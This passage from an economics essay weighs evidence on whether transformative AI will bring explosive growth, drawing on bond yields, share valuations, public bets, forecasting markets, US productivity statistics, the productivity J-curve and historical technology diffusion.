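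Imas and co-authors have scenarios at both ends of this range. If AI takes on the nonphysical work of research, output in computer science and statistics rises 15-fold, while in some other fields it only doubles, according to EconoTimes. The difference makes sense because a statistician can test an idea on a computer in minutes, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Most of the economy depends on fields that are more like biology. On the *Epoch After Hours* podcast, Phil Trammell adds that factors other than a shortage of researchers may also limit technological growth. If so, even a vast supply of AI researchers would help less than the equation implies.

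The best current evidence comes from AI research, where conditions are unusually favorable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

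The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress. But the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Even if AI did that share instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, research would go less than twice as fast. The help is also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the remaining 54% could shrink quickly, and the doubled-research case would look too cautious for software.

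Erdil has helped build the case for explosive growth, so his forecasts help show how far apart the two sides are. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On that timetable, growth would be fastest near the end of the 15-year period that Moll and Imas consider, or after it, and they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

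## Interest rates, share prices and bets

Someone who expects to be several times richer in the 2030s has a reason to save less and borrow more today. If enough people expected this, borrowers would compete for scarce savings, and real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would rise. Bond investors have far more at stake than people who make forecasts in interviews, so long-term interest rates offer a possible check on the AI insiders' predictions.

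### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) makes this argument in detail and adds that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to go extremely badly, as well as if they expect it to go extremely well. People who think AI will kill everyone within 20 years have little reason to save for retirement.

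The usual formula is the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + growth of spending per person ÷ willingness to shift spending over time

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting to spend, even if they expected to be no richer. Willingness to shift spending measures how much people change the timing of their spending when interest rates change. If impatience is 1% a year and willingness is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If willingness is 0.5, growth of 10% gives 21%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one percentage point to the rate.

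The yield on a 30-year bond depends on expected growth over all 30 years. Suppose investors were certain that growth would be 2% for 15 years and then 30% for 15 years, an average of 16%. With the first set of values, the bond would yield about 17% after inflation. In August 2025 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of about 2.65%. Expected short-term real rates are lower still. Haver Analytics reports that forecasters raised their expected real policy rate for the US from around 0.7% to 1% between January and mid-2026.

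Bond investors are clearly not certain of explosive growth, but they could think it fairly likely. The table uses the same assumptions, except that explosive growth is possible rather than certain, and growth stays at 2% if it doesn't happen.

| Chance of explosive growth after 15 years | Approximate real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10% |
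| 100% | 17% |

The yield rises slowly at first as the probability of explosive growth increases, because an extra dollar would be worth very little to people who had become dozens of times richer. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the case where growth stays normal. A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yield, and ordinary events move yields by more than that. The 30-year real yield was slightly below zero in 2021.

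In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The table is also consistent with a third possibility, that investors give explosive growth a modest probability. Low rates are strong evidence against investors widely and confidently expecting such growth, but only weak evidence against their giving it a one-in-five chance.

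### The evidence that growth and interest rates move together

Chow and colleagues compare yields on inflation-linked bonds with later GDP growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. They find that higher real rates tend to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They get similar results for 89 countries when they estimate real rates by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields. They also find that real rates rise when expected growth does.

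The bond data contain less information than the number of data points suggests. The US series runs from 1999 to 2022, so only about four starting years have a full 20 years of growth after them, and those 20-year periods overlap almost completely. Earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship between interest rates and growth. None of these countries had growth close to 30%, so extending the pattern that far depends on theory.

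One weakness of the theory is that interest rates can reflect a belief only if people with a lot of money hold it. A few thousand AI researchers can't move the market for US government debt by borrowing against their future wealth, because banks lend against current income and collateral. A hedge fund that agreed with them could bet against long-term bonds, but it might lose money for years before other investors changed their minds. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

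Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". One way to develop this point is to ask what growth will let people buy. If it only brings more of the same goods, a rich person has little use for another dollar. But if it brings a drug that adds 20 healthy years to life, people may save for it, which would hold interest rates down.

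Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own shares. Everyone else may expect to become poorer, and so wants to save more in safe assets.

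Finally, uncertainty makes people cautious, so a worker who thinks AI might double her salary or eliminate her job may save more than one who expects a normal career. Rapid automation is likely to bring both unequal gains and uncertainty, so low interest rates are a less reliable sign of low growth expectations than the Ramsey rule implies.

### What happens to bond yields when new AI models come out

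If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond prices should move when they learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this using the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that random dates produced changes this large about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time when they looked at 30. Another test, which shifts the yield data in time, gave weaker results.

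They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Over the shorter period, random dates showed a fall as large as this less than 1% of the time. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13 releases.

The pattern is fairly convincing evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument predicts a rise. In a simple model, the fall means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which would leave very little of the usual 2% growth. Alternatively, the releases could have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by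 a total of almost 3 points. But then investors must have put that probability at 3% a year or more in 2022, when few of them had thought about the question. Neither reading is believable, so the simple model is probably wrong.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. One is Maresca's, in which the people who set bond prices expect to lose from AI. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain, which increases demand for safe assets.

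A further explanation is that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would hold the debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the official baseline. The explanation is plausible, but if investors had become less worried about the debt, one would expect the price of insurance against a US default to have fallen around the model releases, and it barely changed.

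Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones. This fits the explanations based on who gains from AI, since an open model benefits many users while a closed one earns more for its owner. But the comparison splits an already small number of events into two groups, and the difference may not last.

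Investors and central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a policymaker who expects AI to raise them, because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less as they anticipate higher wages. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower rates over the next several years even if it eventually raises growth.

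A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret. S&P Global (2026) attributes its forecast of higher long-term rates partly to large budget deficits and heavy government debt. Another possible cause is borrowing to pay for more than $10 trillion of AI investment by 2030, which Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discuss in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). Such borrowing could raise rates even if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

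### What share prices say about growth

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields as a measure of optimism about AI. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it may also raise the interest rate investors use to convert those profits into today's money, and the second effect can be larger. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the model releases.

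High valuations do imply high future profits. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year, and AI companies pay them nothing until 2036, after which profits grow by 3% a year. For every $1 trillion the companies are worth today, profits in 2036 must then be about $108 billion:

$1 trillion × 1.08¹⁰ × (0.08 − 0.03) = $108 billion

Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in market value in October 2025, so $10 trillion is a reasonable round number for the AI industry. That value would require annual profits of about $1.1 trillion, or 2.3% of US GDP in 2036 if GDP grows from $31.5 trillion in 2026 by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation.

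That would be an enormous profit for one industry, but it doesn't require fast growth. Even if all of it came from new output, GDP would be only 2.3% higher after ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The increase could be smaller. If advertisers move their spending from a search engine to a chatbot, the chatbot's owner gets richer but GDP may hardly change. Much of the profit could also come from customers abroad.

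The gain in GDP could also be much larger than the profits, because competition may force AI companies to pass most of the benefit on to customers. If they kept a tenth of it, the same $1.1 trillion in profits would imply a 23% gain in GDP, or about two percentage points of extra growth a year. A $10 trillion valuation is therefore compatible with forecasts from both camps. Fast growth in the companies' sales doesn't show which camp is right either. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026, but a company can do that while the economy grows by 2%.

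*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from what companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of US GDP, though some of the spending is abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

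Wachter and Wachter reason that companies would risk bankruptcy by spending so much on AI unless they expected a large rise in productivity. To justify the investment planned through 2027, the AI sector must become about 2.7 times as productive. This alone adds 5 percentage points to total growth by 2030. They also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years, which raise the total to as much as 58 points.

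The first result is a useful estimate of what the companies are counting on. The larger numbers depend on the 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose that figure to make the scenarios cover the range of industry forecasts, so the larger numbers aren't independent support for those forecasts. Companies can also all be wrong at the same time, as the telecommunications companies were.

Their model does help explain the puzzle about interest rates. In it, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but is so uncertain that the rate on safe bonds rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. If the model is right, investors could expect growth of more than three times today's rate and bond yields would rise only slightly.

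### The bet on 15% growth

One advantage of a bet is that both sides must agree on exactly what they are predicting. In August 2026 Ben Moll offered one on X, with the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

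The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The parties will adjust the payments for inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money in escrow. The stakes have apparently grown since then. In November, EconoTimes reported the economist Arnold Kling's description of a bet in which Moll risks $80,000 to win $20,000. According to Kling, Dwarkesh Patel is also on the fast-growth side, and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's.

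At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen should put the chance above 20% and Moll and Ho below it. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls this "a genuine and important disagreement" and sides with Moll.

The break-even point also changes if money is worth less in a world of explosive growth. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners in that world, they would be risking $1 to win the equivalent of $2, and would need a probability above one in three to make the bet worthwhile. Losing would also hurt Moll correspondingly less. The same reasoning links growth to interest rates, and it makes the 20% break-even point a poor measure of what either side believes.

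The bet tests only a very extreme outcome. If growth were 10 to 15% a year, as Dario Amodei has suggested, the fast-growth side would normally still lose. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with total growth of 15% in 2030, might narrowly miss, because population growth would make growth per person slightly lower. Moll could therefore win the bet even if he is wrong about double-digit growth. A bet on whether growth will average more than 5%, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline, would test their view much better.

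Earlier bets set even higher thresholds. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has bet Ted Sanders that world output or world energy use will rise more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year by 2043. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan offers to bet against Barnett on the same theme, even though he expects to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that he still expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet.

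### Forecasting markets

Forecasting sites collect many people's probabilities for the same question, but few people have answered their questions about growth. Mantic's *Will the US economy still be normal* shows figures from a spring 2026 market on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Traders gave a probability of about 85% that real US GDP in February 2029 would be between 30% below and 35% above its level three years earlier. The upper limit equals growth of 10.5% a year. The remaining 15% or so covers both faster growth and a collapse of more than 30%.

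The same market gave roughly a one-in-four chance that US labor productivity would grow by more than 8% in one year or 20% over three, which is far more optimistic than almost any economist's forecast. But traders use play money, so they risk no real money by betting on a dramatic outcome, and a few enthusiasts can shift the odds on a question that gets little attention.

Metaculus, which collects forecasts without a betting market, has a question on when world output will first rise by more than 30% in a year. By June 2026 only 144 people had answered it, compared with more than 1,900 for the site's main question on when general AI will arrive. Its forecasters have therefore given much more attention to the technology's arrival than to its effect on growth. Since late 2023 they have put the probability of human-level AI by 2040 above 95%.

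## Productivity data so far

The bets on explosive growth run into the 2030s, but there are already nearly four years of output data since chatbots became popular. US productivity has lately grown faster than it did in the 2010s. AI probably explains only a small part of the improvement so far, and a small effect now is weak evidence of how large it will become.

### US growth and productivity in 2026

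US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it exaggerates short swings. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

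Labor productivity is just as volatile. Output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The first-quarter rate was 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The change over a full year, which is a better guide, was 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so productivity growth has recovered from a poor decade but is not unusually high.

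TFP figures come out only once a year. The latest are in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March, and the 2025 numbers are preliminary.

| Period | Labor productivity | TFP | Capital per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% a year | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
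| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, even though AI models improved a great deal that year and many more people used them. This counts against the view that AI is already lifting the whole economy, but one year of data is weak evidence. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, TFP grew by 3.9% in 2021 and shrank by 1.1% in 2022, and AI caused neither change.

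Changes in measurement can also be as large as the effect AI might have on productivity. Britain's statistics office recently found that it had been overestimating the hours people work. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, reports that correcting this raised average productivity growth for 2009 to 2019 from 0.7% a year to 1.3%. That 0.6-percentage-point revision is larger than several forecasts of AI's total contribution to growth. On the new measure, British output per hour grew by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as in the US.

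Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the pickup in US productivity growth probably reflects things that began before generative AI spread. They did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

### Building data centers and using AI

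A new data center adds to GDP as soon as a company builds it, even if its computers are never put to good use. People who use AI add to GDP by producing more than they could before. Most forecasts in the earlier sections are about the gains from using AI, while much of the recent growth comes from building data centers. Brown credits the AI buildout and software investment, along with consumer spending, for the large upward revision to third-quarter growth.

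Investment by the five largest technology companies was on course to almost double in 2026, to $755 billion, an increase equal to about 1.2% of US GDP. But many of the chips come from Asia, and imports don't count toward GDP. If half the extra money went on imports, the building effect would directly add roughly 0.6 percentage points to growth. This would be smaller after inflation, because the boom has pushed up the price of memory chips and other parts, as Carollo and colleagues document.

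This boost depends on how fast spending rises, not on how high it is. If the same companies invest $755 billion again in 2027, their direct contribution to growth that year will be zero. If they cut back, it will be negative, even if AI keeps getting more useful.

TFP is the better measure of the effect of using AI, because it leaves out the contribution of extra capital such as data centers. BLS estimates that in 2025, extra capital per hour worked added 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth and TFP added 0.8. Capital per hour was growing more slowly than in 2000–2007, so through 2025 the data-center boom was too small to stand out among all the country's other buildings and machines. It may be easier to see in the 2026 figures, due in spring 2027.

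### Which industries have become more productive

Productivity has risen most in the industries that use AI most, as one would expect if AI were responsible for the pickup. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, with the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% overall.

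The information sector has long been exceptional, though, with growth averaging 7.7% a year since 2010, so only the extra 6 percentage points are new. The sector produces about 5 or 6% of US GDP, so this acceleration adds about 0.3 percentage points to economy-wide productivity growth. Some of that comes from building AI rather than using it, since a data center produces a lot with very few workers.

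Morgan Stanley found a similar pattern across more industries. Twelve industries with high exposure to AI accounted for about 83% of recent US productivity growth, while the other 52 grew weakly or shrank, according to the Chinese financial site Cnfol (2026). The bank attributes the gains mainly to rising output and extra capital, though it sees early signs of AI replacing workers in some areas, according to Eastmoney (2026), another Chinese site. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter.

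Anthropic's Peter McCrory thinks the stronger growth in industries that use a lot of AI is a real effect and easy to see. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is less sure. Zhao reports that at their September event, Furman couldn't say whether AI had contributed half a percentage point of the total productivity gain since 2019 or nothing at all. The industry figures fit McCrory's view but don't prove it, because the same industries were already improving quickly before generative AI existed.

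### From faster tasks to finished products

Many experiments find that AI speeds up particular tasks by 20 to 50%, but productivity across the economy has hardly changed, partly because people still do most of their work without AI. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, estimates that American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. The workers reported time savings equal to about 1.6% of all working hours. Spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.6% a year, and it raises output only if people use the saved time to produce something.

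Companies' self-reported gains also need to be checked against national productivity growth. Morgan Stanley puts the average net productivity gain from AI at 8.2 to 12.3% across industries, according to Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* (2026). If every firm in the country had recently gained 8%, labor productivity could hardly have grown by only 2.4% in the past year, so such numbers must describe particular firms or uses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, found that about 70% of firms used AI but more than 80% had noticed no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

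Programming is the best field for tracing whether gains on individual tasks carry through to the finished product, because programmers took up AI early and software development leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra work wasn't obviously worse.

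That result is impressive, but it measures code changes, which are a step toward a product. Everyone at the company also knew the target, and developers can meet a target for code changes partly by splitting large changes into small ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Before releasing a program, somebody has to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and fix whatever breaks, and these steps limit releases.

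If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the 30% rise in releases implies that coding used to be about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. A larger rise would require speeding up other work, such as review and testing, which AI can also do.

The last step, from releases to GDP, also loses some of the gain. GDP counts what customers pay for software, so a program that nobody downloads adds very little. Much software is never sold. A bank's programmers, for example, write code for the bank, and statisticians value it roughly at what it cost to make, which is mostly the programmers' pay. If the programmers write twice as much useful code for the same salaries, measured investment in software hardly changes. The benefit appears later, if the bank serves more customers or needs fewer staff.

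### The productivity J-curve

Firms usually have to spend time and money reorganizing before a new technology pays off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm's employees work 1,000 hours a week, and for a year they spend 100 of those hours cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and learning to supervise AI agents. With the same staff, the firm sells about 10% less than it could have. It has made an investment, but the statistics don't include better procedures, so the firm looks less productive. Later it produces more with no visible new investment, and its productivity looks better than it is.

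Furman said he had produced 900,000 lines of code with AI over six months. He expected this to make him more productive for the rest of his life, but he had little else to show for those six months. McCrory likewise thinks companies are in a costly period of experimentation.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would raise the level of US TFP in 2017 by 15.9%. The error in measured growth, however, depends on how fast hidden investment rises. If it stays at 3% of GDP every year, measured growth is about right.

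This limits how much the J-curve can explain today. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, unrecorded investment in AI would have to rise by about 3% of GDP, or $950 billion a year. If it were all staff time, it would come to about two hours a week for every worker in the country. That seems too much, since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The J-curve is unlikely to be hiding a boom, though it may be hiding a few tenths of a percentage point of growth.

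### How quickly AI is spreading

Electricity took about 40 years to change manufacturing. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the historian Paul David notes that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply about half until around 1920. The first factories to electrify often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, when owners put a small motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

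Computers followed the same pattern over a shorter period. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, some 15 years after the IBM personal computer went on sale, and the faster growth lasted about a decade.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, is often cited for the claim that diffusion takes decades, for example in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but that newer technologies spread faster, so the average is a poor forecast for AI.

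AI is reaching people faster than personal computers or the internet did. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. When the earlier technologies were about as old, about 20% of people used personal computers and 30% used the internet. But having tried AI is a much weaker sign of commitment than buying a computer was in 1984, because people can use AI on a free website, while a computer cost a family thousands of dollars.

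Depth of use matters more for productivity, and it is growing from a low level. McCrory says that people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about half of US occupations, but that it does not automate all the tasks in any occupation. In *Firm Data on AI*, executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Large companies are now increasing their use quickly. According to another Cnfol report (2026), a Morgan Stanley survey of American firms, published on December 2, suggests that their spending on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, could double in 2027. The survey also suggests that firms now use AI for much more than programming.

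In earlier transitions, rearranging the factory or office around the machine took the most time. AI runs on computers that firms already own, but there is little evidence yet that firms are reorganizing around it any faster than before.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits will never appear in GDP or productivity figures. GDP mostly counts goods and services that people pay for, so it leaves out a parent's use of a free chatbot to plan meals, help with homework or understand a medical letter. The main BLS productivity measures cover even less. They exclude general government, nonprofit institutions and households, so if AI halves the time a state school spends on paperwork, the gain isn't counted.

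When a client gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP won't necessarily fall for long, because the client will probably spend the money on something else and the lawyer may find other work. But the statistics will show the client's gain only if price indexes count the switch as a drop in the price of legal advice, which they generally don't.

Economists estimate the value of free services by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give them up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered people different sums to give up access for a month, and the average user wanted $98. Across about 82 million regular users in the US, that comes to $97 billion over 2024. The main providers' US revenue from generative AI was only about $7 billion that year.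 Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the yearly value at $172 billion by early 2026.

These estimates are rough because people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. The total also can't simply be added to GDP, which has never counted the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it, even when that difference is large, as it is for tap water.

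Even taken at face value, these sums are small compared with the differences between growth forecasts. The later estimate equals about 0.55% of US GDP. If the two estimates are comparable, the uncounted value grew by around $75 billion in a year and a half, so including it would have raised growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year. That is twice Acemoglu's forecast for TFP, but far too little to turn 2% growth into the double-digit growth that some AI insiders expect. The uncounted value could grow further if AI starts giving people free medical or legal help they would otherwise have gone without.

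### What the data can settle

Productivity data are much better at detecting large effects than small ones. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by one percentage point, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI and don't carry over from year to year. The average of several years is less noisy, and one can work out how many years it would take for AI's effect to be twice as large as the remaining noise:

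years needed = (2 ÷ AI's effect in percentage points)²

An effect of one point a year would take four years to show up, and half a point would take 16. The 1.8 points that Anthropic estimates would take less than two years once the effect had fully arrived. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800 years, so national totals alone can't confirm or refute his forecast, though they can rule out a much larger effect.

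In the years since ChatGPT's release, 2023 to 2025, total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019. With only three years of data, the margin of error on this difference of 0.7 percentage points is about 1.2 points either way, so the figures are consistent with anything from no AI effect to one larger than any bank has forecast.

Korinek and colleagues make a similar point about jobs. They write that the muted effects so far could mean that AI's impact will stay small, or that a much more extreme change has only just begun. Their scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so weak data from 2025 and 2026 can't count against the extreme scenario or in favor of the modest one. The data do count against forecasts of large effects by now. Epoch's default path has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which the figures due in early 2028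 will almost certainly contradict.

The scenarios diverge quickly after that. For the US economy to be 32% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, annual growth from 2028 to 2030 would have to average more than 9 percentage points higher than without AI. Even if most of the extra growth came at the end, growth in 2028 would probably have to exceed 5%. The table lists what to look for.

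| Observation | If AI's effect stays modest | If the extreme scenario has begun | When the answer should be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth in 2028 | Below 2.5% in a normal year | Probably above 5% | Early 2029 |
| Productivity in industries that buy AI, such as insurance and law | Little faster than before | Much faster in most office-based industries | 2028–2029 |
| Finished products, such as software releases and downloads | Far behind the rise in coding | Catching up with it | 2027–2028 |
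| Office workers' pay compared with pay in manual and care work | Changes slowly | Falls sharply | 2028–2029 |
| Productivity of firms that reorganized around AI in 2024–2026 | Similar to their competitors' | Pulling well ahead | 2028 |

GDP is the most obvious test, but a recession or a collapse in data-center building could hide a real gain from AI for a year or two. Comparisons between industries, occupations or firms are less vulnerable because a recession affects both groups. Comparing early adopters with their competitors also helps test the J-curve, the idea that productivity gains come only after firms have reorganized around a new technology. If firms that spent 2025 reorganizing are no more productive than their competitors by the end of 2028, that explanation will be hard to defend.

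Workers' share of income is another figure to watch. Pay and benefits came to 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to BLS. (Korinek and colleagues' figure of 60% uses a different definition.) One would expect the share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but it has been drifting down since about 2000, and it also falls whenever profits jump, as they did this year. In the extreme scenario it drops by 15 percentage points by 2030. A fall of three or four points in one year, without a recession, would be hard to explain unless AI were replacing workers.

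## How much economists have written about AGI

Until clearer data are available, anyone who wants to know how AGI would affect growth has to rely mainly on theory. Economists have written little of it, though nobody appears to have published a count of the papers on AGI or transformative AI in the leading economics journals or among the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the US organization through which many economists first circulate their research.

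The closest available count covers all kinds of AI. Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* (2025) reports a finding by Eamon Duede and colleagues that the share of economics papers about or using AI rose tenfold in five years, to 5%. That share would include a study that used machine learning to measure crops from satellite photographs, so it is a poor measure of interest in AGI.

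Much of the new work concerns AI that people already use. Ben Greiner compiles a list of new working papers on AI, usually every week. *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25* (Greiner, 2026) includes a paper on AI and self-control, a comment on how language models affect scientific output, and a paper on "productivity paradoxes" when people work with AI. None of these three titles suggests a paper about AGI, though three titles are a tiny sample.

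The numbering of NBER working papers allows a rough estimate of the share about transformative AI. A research agenda for transformative AI from September 2025 is number 34,256, and a paper on automated AI research from May 2026 is number 35,155, which implies about 1,300 papers a year. An NBER conference on transformative AI in September 2025 produced 16 papers, or about 1.2% of a year's total. If economists wrote another 16 outside the conference that year, the share would be about 2.5%.

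Whether this is neglect depends on how likely one thinks AGI is. Tom Cunningham, who compiled the collection of growth forecasts, works at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. He thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all nonphysical tasks within ten years. Joel Becker's *Economists, mobilize* quotes Cunningham's conclusion that economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or Covid. By that standard, 1 or 2% of papers is far too little, though an economist who considers AGI a fantasy would think it plenty.

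### From Herbert Simon to a small specialty

Economists have long known about the question. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would become technically able to do any work a person can, though he expected people to stay employed. William Nordhaus first circulated his tests for an approaching singularity in 2015, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

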